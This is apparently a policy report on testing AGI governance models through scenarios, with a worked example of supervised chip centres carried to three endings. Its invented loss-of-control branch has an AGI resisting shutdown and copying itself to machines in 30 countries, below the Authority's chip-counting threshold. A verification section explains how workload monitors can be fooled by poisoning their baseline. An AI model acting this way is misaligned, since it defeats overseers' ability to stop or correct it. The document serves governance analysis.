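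| Works for members, but outsiders defect | Every member passes inspection | A country outside trains forbidden systems | Members drop their own safety rules to catch up |
| Works for a time, then decays | Members comply for ten years | Inspections lapse | The race restarts with more computing power |

Safety measures can themselves concentrate power. MIRI's *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's research acknowledges that any safe path probably gives fewer parties control over how AI develops. It describes lasting authoritarian rule as a much greater danger if one country already has a decisive lead when development stops than if many countries have built the means to stop it together. A scenario should therefore specify who was ahead when the governance model took effect.

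Withholding benefits can also make people less safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent. The delay eventually does more harm than good, though probably only after decades.

Outsiders can make a governance model fail without finishing an AGI. In *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, Wood (2024) imagines a licensing agency whose members include the United States, China and the EU. The agency restricts advanced chips to licence holders and is secretly building its own AGI. Spies pass its designs to two projects outside the agreement, which pull ahead by skipping safety checks. The agency attacks them with nuclear weapons, fails to stop them, and cuts its own checks to go faster. Its AGI then kills almost everyone. The story could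 have ended in a mixed success if the members had kept to their own safety rules.

Decay is a central concern of *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if such a deal collapsed, the world might have ten or even a hundred times more computing power than when the deal began. The new race would then be faster than the one the deal had stopped.

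### The nuclear non-proliferation treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a real example of mixed success. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and members that have them promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

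The NPT has done fairly well at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as Japan less reason to build a bomb. Disarmament has gone much worse. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian. Bandarra (2026) reaches a similar verdict on both aims in *No Consensus, Again*.

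The treaty also concentrates power, because it recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The treaty also shows signs of decay, as its review conferences ended without agreement in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the latest failure mainly on a dispute over Iran, and adds that Russia, China and Iran blocked a smaller agreement on improving the reviews. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that countries still strongly support the treaty in words but do little to follow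 through. However, every obligation stays in force after a failed conference, so it would be stronger evidence of decay if several members withdrew or started building weapons.

An AI treaty with the same record could end in disaster. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system might turn on its owner, whereas a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to. If nine developers each had an independent 1% chance of losing control in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%. A thief can also copy an AI model, and because AI has many peaceful uses, countries give up more by renouncing it than by renouncing bombs. Convergence Analysis notes that an AI treaty is easier in one respect, because a government that expects to lose control of a powerful AI system has a selfish reason not to build it.

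### The end date decides the label

The NPT looked healthier in 2010, when a review conference had just reached agreement, than it did in 2026. A scenario's end date can have an even larger effect on how successful a governance model looks.

Glenn sketched a future in which countries, companies and criminal gangs develop AGIs. Governments hurriedly agree on a treaty to stop one AGI from taking over the world and to keep AGIs away from criminals, but they give nobody the power to enforce it. Other AGIs grow out of developers' online networks and have many owners. As these AGIs interact, a superintelligence emerges without anyone noticing, and things begin to happen that nobody can explain.

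Glenn gives no dates. Suppose governments sign the treaty in 2031 and the superintelligence emerges in 2036. If the scenario ends in 2033, it is a mixed success, because people still control their AGIs and none has taken over, although gangs have AGIs that the police cannot act against. If it ends in 2037, the same treaty and events lead to loss of control.

A scenario should end only after the governance model has been tested on the problem it was designed to solve. The scenarios that The Millennium Project published in August 2026 run to 2035. If AGI arrived in 2034, they would cover only one year of governing it. It is better to end the scenario five years after the first AGI, because the test then lasts equally long whenever AGI arrives. The writer should choose this rule before writing any endings and use it in all three branches. Otherwise she could end the successful branch when the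 agreement is signed and let the failed one run for another decade.

She should then ask what would happen after the end date if the model stayed as it was, which depends on both the size of the yearly risk at that date and whether it is rising or falling. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a 1% yearly risk, which adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth every year, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds 10%, however long the model lasts.

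Nobody can measure that risk for an invented agency, but a writer can test for it by outlining another ten years of the story. She might give a leading member a hostile new president and make training an AI system ten times cheaper. If the agency can cope using its existing powers, the success is reasonably stable. If it survived only because the scenario ended when it did, the writer should call the ending a mixed success that is about to deteriorate.

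Convergence Analysis wants an arrangement that would last several hundred or several thousand years on average before failing. If the yearly risk of failure is constant, it must be 0.1% for the arrangement to last 1,000 years on average. Few governance models could be shown to meet this standard, and Convergence Analysis accepts that a less durable one may be worth having as a way to buy time. A writer can count such a model as a success if its stated aim was to buy time and the scenario describes what replaces it.

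### Success without utopia or luck

A plausible success must be within the actors' reach and stable at the end date, but it need not be a utopia. People may still be poor, bored or angry with their governments. The scenario is more useful if something goes wrong along the way, such as a company hiding a training run, because the reader can then see how the governance model handles it.

*AI 2040* goes well beyond this minimum. By the mid-2030s, AI systems have cured diseases and taken most jobs, and every American receives a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A writer can test which of these details a success needs by removing them one at a time. Without the cures, the treaty would probably still hold. But Astral Codex Ten explains that the political will for the later reforms comes from trustworthy AI advisers, which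 help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices. If those advisers are unreliable or people ignore them, the rest of the plan is at risk.

Luck is harder to remove from a success scenario. Convergence Analysis rejects any strategy that amounts to "getting lucky", such as hoping that an unforeseen technical barrier stops AI development, because it gives nobody anything to do. Wood's one hopeful story depends heavily on luck. An AI-driven campaign nearly wins a British election for an absurd new party, but a second campaign undoes its influence on voters a few days before the vote. The scare persuades other governments to sign a serious safety agreement. AI persuasion software secretly changes the mind of one hostile country's leader, and subordinates remove another leader.

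A success scenario can still begin with an unplanned crisis, provided that governments have a treaty text and trained inspectors ready when it happens. If the scenario would still work with a different crisis three years later, it doesn't depend much on luck.

*AI 2040* acknowledges that its largest assumption is that the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. It still gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together these figures give a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe, which is low for a forecast but high enough to count as a plausible success.

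### Working backwards

A writer who starts from the present may never reach a success, because at each step the actors' easiest choice is often to do nothing. Backcasting starts from the desired end and asks repeatedly what had to happen just before. Applied to *AI 2040*, it gives this list:

1. In 2040, people build a superintelligence that they have good reason to trust.
2. Before that, researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. AI systems as capable as the best human experts help them from the mid-2030s.
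3. Before those systems can help safely, companies have to build data centres that they cannot escape from.
4. Before either country allows systems that capable, the United States and China have to agree to raise the limit on AI capabilities together.
5. Before they can trust that limit, each has to know where the other's chips are and what they are doing.
6. Before that, engineers have to develop monitoring equipment, which would take one to two years.

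The last item is the most useful today. Governments that want a working deal in 2029 should be paying for the equipment by 2027, whether or not negotiations have started.

Backcasting shows which steps a success requires but not why anyone would take them. The writer then has to go through the steps in chronological order and give each actor a reason to act. In *AI 2040*, for example, China signs partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

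A theory of victory combines an end state with a strategy for reaching it. Convergence Analysis requires the end state to keep the risk of existential catastrophe negligible and to let humanity change its mind later. The strategy has to be plausible and set out what people should do. It may also need different plans for different futures, such as one if AGI comes within five years and another if it takes twenty.

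Several strategies can lead to the same end state. In 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority to have the sole power to make atomic bombs. He suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, even if this required "one or two wars". The physicist Niels Bohr tried to avoid an arms race through an understanding between Washington and Moscow. Anyone writing a scenario in which an AI agency succeeds must also choose between pressure and agreement.

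Convergence Analysis discusses three theories of victory for AI. The first is a moratorium. The second is defensive acceleration, in which governments speed up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. The third is an "AI leviathan", a powerful AI system that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

Convergence Analysis's rule for judging the leviathan seems mistaken. Under this rule, the leviathan is not worth building if it is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed. Suppose the leviathan has a 40% chance of bad goals and a moratorium has a 30% chance of success. The leviathan would then be ruled out, although its 60% chance of working is twice the moratorium's. If the two failures are equally bad, the leviathan's 40% chance of bad goals should be compared with the moratorium's 70% chance of failure.

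People who disagree about the end state can still agree on some early steps. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine strategies and finds that better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. A larger American lead over China is less valuable under strategies that try to preserve a balance of power.

### Glenn's success as a chain of premises

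In Glenn's optimistic sketch, AGI develops in parallel with humanity and makes society more ethical. He tells it in a few paragraphs, but it depends on a long chain of premises.

| Premise | How solid it is |
|---|---|
| Experts and companies agree on the values an AGI should start with | Doubtful beyond very general principles |
| They turn those values into standards that auditors can measure | Doubtful, especially for fairness or dignity |
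| The dangers of a race lead governments to sign an enforceable treaty in time | Very weak |
| Software audits every AGI continuously, even as it rewrites its own code | Very weak |
| Interpol freezes any AGI that is unlicensed or has failed an audit | Weak in countries outside the treaty |
| An AGI that starts with good values keeps them and acts on them | Very weak |
| A UN agency's own AGI helps the rules keep up with other AGIs | Fails if the audits fail or the AGI's values change |

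The treaty premise is weak because Glenn's two sketches begin with much the same race, and he does not explain why they diverge. In one, the danger leads governments to create an agency with real powers, while in the other it leads to a hasty treaty without any. In a later essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part II*, he makes the good outcome depend on licensing and global governance being effective before anyone releases AGI on the internet. That gives governments a deadline, but a success branch still has to show why they meet it.

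Glenn himself raises the main doubts about the audits. He asks whether anyone could inspect an AGI that hid its newly written code, and whether an AGI could be kept from learning how auditors evaluate it. He supports the premise about values by comparing ethical decisions with driving, which he expects AI to do more safely than people. But ethical mistakes are harder to count than crashes, because people disagree about what an ethical mistake is.

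He also describes a variant in which implants connect some people's brains to AI, so that humans and AGI develop together. This might give people more influence over AGI, but it adds the assumption that people would influence the machine more than it influences them.

### Halting or continuing

A governance model can succeed by stopping AI development, as in MIRI's Off Switch and Halt, or by letting it continue under oversight, as in Plan A. Both plans need an international agreement to control advanced chips, and both include a pause. MIRI wants development to stop before anyone builds systems that surpass human experts. Under Plan A, development continues until the mid-2030s and then pauses at about the level of the best human experts.

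Under a halt, nobody has to contain a system they do not understand. People can lift a halt later, but they may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. MIRI adds that a long halt would give societies time to prepare for lost jobs and new weapons. To be stable, the halt would have to cover every dangerous activity everywhere. MIRI would therefore restrict the publication of better algorithms as well as access to chips, since a good enough algorithm could remove the need for large data centres.

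The case for continuing is that a halt may not last long enough. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear arms, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% might gain a decisive advantage in little more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but thinks that a billion fast, trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few.

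Critics of Plan A worry about what it lets people build and publish. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that open research would probably produce an algorithm so efficient that controls on data centres would no longer matter. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say to one another would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules if there was political support for them. He also called a long halt a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

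Plan A's response to a broken deal is less convincing. It proposes that both countries destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that a new race would start from the level at which the deal began. But by then only 8% of Americans would have jobs, and AI would be producing most of the wealth that everyone else lived on. A US president would have to wreck the economy just when trust in China had collapsed.

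The choice between halting and continuing depends largely on how long a deal can last and how well people can contain AI. Suppose halting requires a deal to last 40 years, continuing requires one to last 12, and any deal has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The deal has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of lasting long enough for halting and an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of lasting long enough for continuing. If continuing also carries a 15% chance that the AI systems escape control, its chance of success falls to 75%. If the chance of escape is 40%, the chance of success falls to 53% and halting is better.

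These figures are invented, and they rest on the assumption that every collapse is equally bad. But a halt that collapsed after 30 years would leave behind 30 years of safety research and fewer large data centres, which is a point in its favour. A writer who prefers either course should give her own estimates for both dangers, since MIRI's supporters and the AI Futures Project disagree more about those estimates than about the need for a treaty.

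### Complacency and advocacy

Success stories may make people complacent. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped organise a 2025 workshop on life after AGI, hoped the workshop would show people that there was "basically no plan or positive vision". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he feared that it would instead give the impression that experts had the situation under control. A detailed success story could have the same effect, especially since experiments have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of a future they can picture.

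Success stories can also serve as advertisements. The Millennium Project said in the press release for its scenarios that the report "is designed to change course", and it has long recommended a UN role in governing AGI. An organisation that wants a particular agency has an obvious reason to make that agency's success look easy. But a success story may fail even as advocacy. One reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians.

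Defenders such as Astral Codex Ten answer that governments need to know what they are aiming for before they can regulate AI sensibly. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as a minimum that rival proposals should have to beat. A detailed plan is also easier to criticize. Algorism, which published a critique of Plan A, praised it for setting out actions year by year, because the weaknesses of vaguer proposals are hard to find on paper.

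This reply justifies describing the goal, but not hiding how hard it is to reach. *AI 2040* reduced that danger by including a low estimate of Plan A's chances. A writer who gives no probabilities can at least mark the weakest premises and present the successful ending alongside the two worse ones. Duvenaud does not think people should write less about good futures. He wished the workshop's speakers had offered more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because outsiders would then have seen how undeveloped the thinking was.

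## One governance model carried to three outcomes

The supervised-chips model divided participants in the Millennium Project's survey more than the other four governance models did, which makes it a good one to test with scenarios. The three stories in this section are illustrations written for this report.

### From one sentence to a set of rules

In a single sentence, the survey describes internationally supervised computing centres for the most powerful chips, with symmetric access for treaty members. Participants' comments, published by The Millennium Project, show how much this leaves open. One participant thought there was no time to define "most powerful" and preferred to track chip sales, shipments and electricity use. Another observed that companies develop AI for profit and governments to get ahead of their rivals, so both would lose by handing it over. The same person expected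 the centres to attract hackers. Others feared that a few companies would gain a monopoly, or asked what would happen if a local law, such as the US Patriot Act, required access to a centre.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, supplies many of the missing rules. It covers any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to register these chips and move them into declared facilities.

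Unlike the survey's model, the draft bans large training runs and lets owners keep using their own chips for permitted work, instead of giving every member equal access. Its council, at first only the United States and China, must agree unanimously before inspectors visit a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The example below gives that decision to a director instead, and calls the supervising body the Authority to distinguish it from the licensing agency in earlier examples.

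| Question | Rule in the example |
|---|---|
| Who joins? | Any country, once the United States and China have both ratified the treaty |
| What does the Authority count? | Every set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s |
| Where do the chips go? | Into 12 centres in six host countries, including the United States and China. Owners keep the chips and receive rent for them |
| Who may develop AI? | Any company or government from a member country, with a licence for each large training run |
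| What is equal access? | Users from all member countries pay the same price for computing time, and hosts get no priority |
| Who inspects? | Inspectors based at the centres, using sensors. The director can also order a visit to a suspected site in any member country within 24 hours |
| What triggers a shutdown? | An unlicensed training run, an AI system evading its controls, or simultaneous alarms from 1,000 chips that the operator cannot explain within an hour |
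| Who enforces it? | The director cuts the power at once, and a council of the six hosts reviews the decision within a week |
| Who settles disputes over access? | The same council, by consensus |
| What about outsiders? | Members sell them no AI chips and rent them no computing time |

The access rule is the most debatable choice. "Symmetric" could also mean that each country gets the same number of hours, which would give Luxembourg as much as India, or that each gets hours in proportion to its population. Charging everyone the same price is simpler to run, but it favours countries that can afford to pay.

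### How far verification works in 2026

The Authority has to track new chips, find existing ones that are hidden, and check what the chips in its centres are doing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smugglers who legally import chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time.

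One remedy is for a server at a known location to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, which verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

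This is still far from international supervision. An American company runs the software to support audits by the US government. Nvidia has announced no penalties for providers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location tracking could give the United States a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) also points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in another country.

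Deliberately hidden chips are a bigger problem. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if the owner is trying to hide it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

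Checking how chips are used has worked well in small tests. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A program learned to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

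At that rate, a centre with 60,000 chips would have almost 7,000 false alarms an hour, so the director in the example acts only when 1,000 chips raise alarms simultaneously.

The method is also vulnerable to an operator who secretly trains an AI system while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, because the monitor may then treat training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. Inspectors can check a monitor by running some training themselves, but this monitor would have passed because it still recognised ordinary training.

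Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, inspectors have to check what people ask those systems to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such checks give high confidence only if they cover virtually all the relevant chips, because running an AI system takes relatively few chips.

### The shared starting point

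The treaty takes effect in January 2029, and by December the 12 centres hold all the declared chips. A company in one of the host countries has kept back 6,000 H100-equivalents and installed them in a disused cold store.

In January 2031 the company trains the first AGI under licence at a supervised centre. It secretly copies the AGI to the cold store and sets it to work on training methods that need less computing power. Two years later the company applies to train a far more capable successor, and the Authority refuses because the company cannot show how it would contain the system. Training the successor would take six months on 60,000 chips, or five years on the 6,000 in the cold store.

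All three stories end in January 2036, five years after the first AGI. They start with the same eight assumptions.

| | Kind | Assumption | Support in 2026 | Changed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technology | Sensors detect unlicensed training at the centres within a day | Good results, but on single chips | None |
| 2 | Technology | The AGI in the cold store finds no much cheaper way to train its successor | Weak, since training methods have been improving quickly | **Loss of control** |
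| 3 | Technology | Nobody can recognise the cold store from outside as a data centre | Fairly strong for a site of this size | None |
| 4 | Motives | The United States and China join and stay | Weak, since they have agreed to talks but not to inspections | None |
| 5 | Motives | Hosts respect equal access because their own companies need centres abroad | Unknown | **Mixed success** |
| 6 | Institutions | Hosts let the Authority's staff carry out a shutdown | Untested | None |
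| 7 | Institutions | No large shipment of new chips escapes the register after 2029 | Fair, because few companies make them | None |
| 8 | Order of events | The register is in place before the first AGI | Unknown | None |

### Plausible success

All eight assumptions hold. The AGI finds no method that would make the cold store useful, so in March 2033 the company starts training the successor at its home centre and disguises the training as ordinary work for customers. Sensors on thousands of chips raise the alarm that evening. The company cannot explain the pattern, and the director cuts the power.

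The host government is angry but lets the Authority's engineers in. Invoices in the company's files lead inspectors to the cold store. In June the host's parliament debates a bill that would give national companies first use of the country's centres. Banks and carmakers there run their AI at centres abroad and warn that other hosts would retaliate, so the bill fails.

The discovery embarrasses the Authority, which had missed 6,000 chips for four years. In 2034 it compares every manufacturer's sales records with the register and offers an amnesty. Two other companies declare hidden chips. In 2035 the Authority licenses a more capable system after outside researchers spend eight months trying to break the system's containment.

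In January 2036, 38% of computing time goes to users from countries without a centre. They complain about the price, and companies complain that licences take too long. But no one has trained a dangerous system, and members still have the access the treaty promised.

### Mixed success

Assumption 5 changes. By 2033 the host's companies do all their computing at home, so the host has little to lose by breaking the rule on access.

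The company again disguises its training run, the sensors detect it, and the director cuts the power. Inspectors find the cold store. But the shutdown stops services that hospitals and shops in the host country rely on, and voters blame the foreigners who ordered it. In June parliament passes the law giving national companies first use of the country's centres.

Other members complain to the council, but it decides by consensus and the host blocks every proposal. In 2034 two more hosts pass similar laws, partly because their own companies have lost time at the first host's centres.

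In January 2036, companies from the six host countries use 94% of the computing time and the other 130 members share the rest, despite the treaty's promise of equal access. A health ministry in a country without a centre waits 11 months for computing time to analyse a new strain of tuberculosis. Nineteen members have given notice that they will leave. Inspectors still check every centre and nobody has trained a dangerous system, so humans remain in control, as the treaty promised.

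### Loss of control

Assumption 2 changes in April 2033, when the AGI in the cold store discovers a training method that needs only a ninth of the computing power. The company can then train the successor there in under seven months, without the supervised centre. The Authority doesn't know about the building and has no sensors in it, so no alarm sounds.

The successor is ready in November. Its developers have rewarded it for finishing long tasks, and it has learned to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It is also better than any human at breaking into computers. When an engineer tries to pause it in December, she finds that it has copied itself to machines in 30 countries. Each copy runs on 16 chips or fewer, and the Authority does not count groups of chips that small.

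The company confesses in January 2034. The director shuts down all 12 centres within an hour. This stops none of the copies, and defenders lose the AI systems they were using to trace them. Governments conclude that they would have to switch off nearly every networked computer at once, including those that run hospitals and power grids. Two countries try switching theirs off, but the copies return from countries that did not.

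In January 2036 the copies are still spreading, and no government has a workable plan to remove them.

### Reading the three branches

The plausible-success and mixed-success stories are almost identical until June 2033. They diverge because the Authority can cut the power to an unlicensed training run but cannot do anything to a host that breaks the access rule. An automatic penalty might fix this if it stopped deliveries of new chips. Losing computing time abroad would not trouble a country whose companies no longer use any.

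The director's power to act alone matters just as much, but none of the branches shows this, because the rules are the same in all of them. To test a rule, the writer has to change it and run a branch again. If the council had to agree before a shutdown, for example, the host in the successful branch could block the decision for six months while its company finished the successor. The branch could then end in loss of control even though all eight assumptions still held.

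Stricter limits on chips would not have helped in the loss-of-control branch, because the undiscovered cold store already held 375 times the permitted amount. The Authority needed to find those chips in 2029. It might have done so by comparing sales records, as it does in 2034 in the successful branch.

The other possible repair is to restrict research into training methods that need less computing power. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary, but the survey's model does not include it. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year, which over two years gives the ninefold reduction in the story. The loss-of-control branch therefore follows the past trend, while the successful branch requires that the trend not continue. Nothing in the model would stop it, so anyone who wants to defend the model should start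 by adding a rule that might.

That assumption also provides the most urgent signpost. The Authority could repeat an old training run every year using the latest methods and record how many chips it needs. If the number needed to train a dangerous system fell below 10,000, the Authority could no longer rely on satellites to find a site big enough to train one. A requirement that started at 60,000 chips and fell by two-thirds each year would reach 10,000 in about 20 months.

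The signpost for hidden chips is the gap between the number manufacturers have sold and the number in the register. The signpost for equal access is how much computing the hosts' companies still do abroad. In the mixed-success branch, the companies moved their computing home before parliament passed its law, so tracking this figure would have given some warning.

The exercise cannot show whether the United States and China would join, because every branch assumes they do. It also changes one assumption at a time, so it misses combinations such as a cheaper training method discovered just as a host abandons the treaty.

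It also misses the danger from hackers that the survey participant raised. None of the eight assumptions covers the security of the Authority's own systems, yet all three stories depend on it. An attacker who broke into those systems could make the sensors report that nothing was wrong, or switch off all 12 centres at once.

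## Can scenarios show that one model is better than another?

The three stories about supervised chips exposed gaps in one governance model. A government choosing between that model and Bostrom's open global investment needs to know which of them would turn out better. Anyone who uses scenarios to answer that relies on an argument like this:

1. The writers specify every model to the same depth.
2. Every model faces the same futures.
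3. The events in each story follow from the model's rules and not from the author's hopes.
4. Judges score all the outcomes on one scale.
5. Differences in outcome therefore reflect differences between the models.

The conclusion is reasonable if the premises hold, but each of them fails easily.

### Unequal detail

Someone writing a story about the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has to follow its awkward rules, such as the one that lets either founding member block an inspection. The survey's one-sentence models leave the writer free to add a new power whenever the plot requires one. In the supervised-chips example, the director's power to stop a training run came from the added rules, so her success is no evidence for the survey's version.

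Detail can also count against a model, because a reader can find a dozen faults in a treaty text and none in a slogan.

The best way to make the comparison fairer is to have each governance model's supporters answer the same seven questions, from who may develop advanced AI to who could adopt the model. They should answer within the same word limit and before they see the scenarios used to test their answers.

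Some gaps in a model will remain. Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to leave many details for later, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters of a model can leave a matter open if they say who will settle it. If a gap might change the result, the scenario writer can test two versions of the model. If supervised chips beat a rival model when every country pays the same price, but lose when every country gets the same number of hours, the test has not shown that supervised chips in general are the better model.

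### Different futures

A halt will look good in a scenario where AGI needs an enormous data centre, and a licensing agency will look bad in one where a cheap computer is enough. If each model were tested in the other's scenario, the licensing agency might look better than the halt.

Writers can avoid choosing scenarios that favor their preferred model by using existing ones. Özcan and colleagues describe five futures, and the UK government's set has five more. Neither team wrote its scenarios to compare these governance models, so no model's supporters could have skewed them in its favor.

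But a governance model affects what happens in a scenario, so the scenarios should share only facts that the models do not control, such as how much computing power AGI needs and how hard it is to give AI the intended goals. The date of AGI has to depend on the events in each scenario, because a halt is meant to delay it.

The mix of worlds can also determine which model does better. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American emergency planning. Officials used 15 scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed. Because 12 of the scenarios involved terrorism, the list was weighted towards counterterrorism. Similarly, a set in which alignment is hard in four worlds out of five would favour a halt. The organisers should therefore publish the worlds, and their reasons for choosing them, before anyone writes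 a story.

### Authors, models and endings

The Millennium Project's five scenarios have five authors. Suppose each author in such a project takes a different governance model. An optimist might write about decentralised development and end with prosperity, while a pessimist writes about a UN agency and ends with disaster. A reader cannot tell whether the model, the author or the chosen ending made the difference, because all three changed together. Statisticians call this confounding, and making the stories longer or better researched does not remove it.

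The solution is to write a story for every combination of governance model and outcome. Five models and three outcomes make 15 stories, and setting each in five background worlds makes 75. At 2,000 words each, that is 150,000 words, the length of a long novel. If five authors each wrote all 75, there would be 375 stories, which probably nobody would read in full.

A rotation keeps the total at 75. In this example, five invented authors share the survey's five models:

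| | Multi-stakeholder body | UN agency with partners | Decentralised development | Supervised chips | Two UN divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ewa |
| World 2 | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ewa | Ana |
| World 3 | Carla | Dev | Ewa | Ana | Ben |
| World 4 | Dev | Ewa | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| World 5 | Ewa | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |

Each author takes every model once and every world once, and writes all three endings each time. If Ben is gloomy about everything, his gloom affects all five models equally. The rotation does not correct for an author's fondness for one model, though. If Carla has invested in a decentralised AI company, the endings she writes for that model may still be too favourable.

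The organisers should give some combinations of governance model and world to two authors who work separately. If their two stories differ as much as stories about different models do, the results mostly reflect differences between the authors.

Authors would also have less control over the plot if they used game theory, as *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does, to work out what each player would do from what each stands to gain or lose. A scenario writer could list those gains and losses before writing the plot, and a reader who thinks China would refuse an inspection could then change China's figures and see what follows. The figures are still somebody's judgement, and they strongly affect the result. For example, conditions for cooperation can appear when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model.

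### How a model could fail, and how often

In the set of 75 scenarios, every model has five successes, five mixed successes and five losses of control, because the organisers asked for that split. The scenarios therefore show how each model could fail or succeed, but not how often it would.

Readers can still compare what had to happen for each scenario to end as it did. Suppose a licensing agency loses control to agents no more capable than those of July 2026, while a halt fails only if a country hides 100,000 chips for several years. That is a reason to prefer the halt, at least until the agency's supporters fix the weakness.

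To test how well a governance model performs in a given world, scenario writers must not decide the ending in advance. They are given the model and the world, write what happens up to an agreed end date, and pass the story to judges who do not know who wrote it. Testing five models in five worlds takes only 25 stories, though a second writer for each would be worth the expense.

The judges then have to agree on what they are scoring. A world with safe AI and two dominant governments might get 8 out of 10 from someone who fears extinction and 3 from someone in a country without a vote. Separate scores for control, the distribution of power, access to benefits and the risk of war make this disagreement visible. If one model does at least as well as the others on every score, nobody needs to settle how much each score matters. Otherwise the judges should publish the weight they give to each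 score.

The steps on the scale must also be equal in size for adding or subtracting scores to make sense. If 1 means extinction and 2 means a miserable survival, the step between them is far larger than the step from 8 to 9.

### Robustness and regret

Even with perfect scores, the ranking depends on how people combine them. Here are invented scores for three unnamed models, on a scale whose steps are all equally important:

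| Model | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Weighted average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6.4 | 5 |
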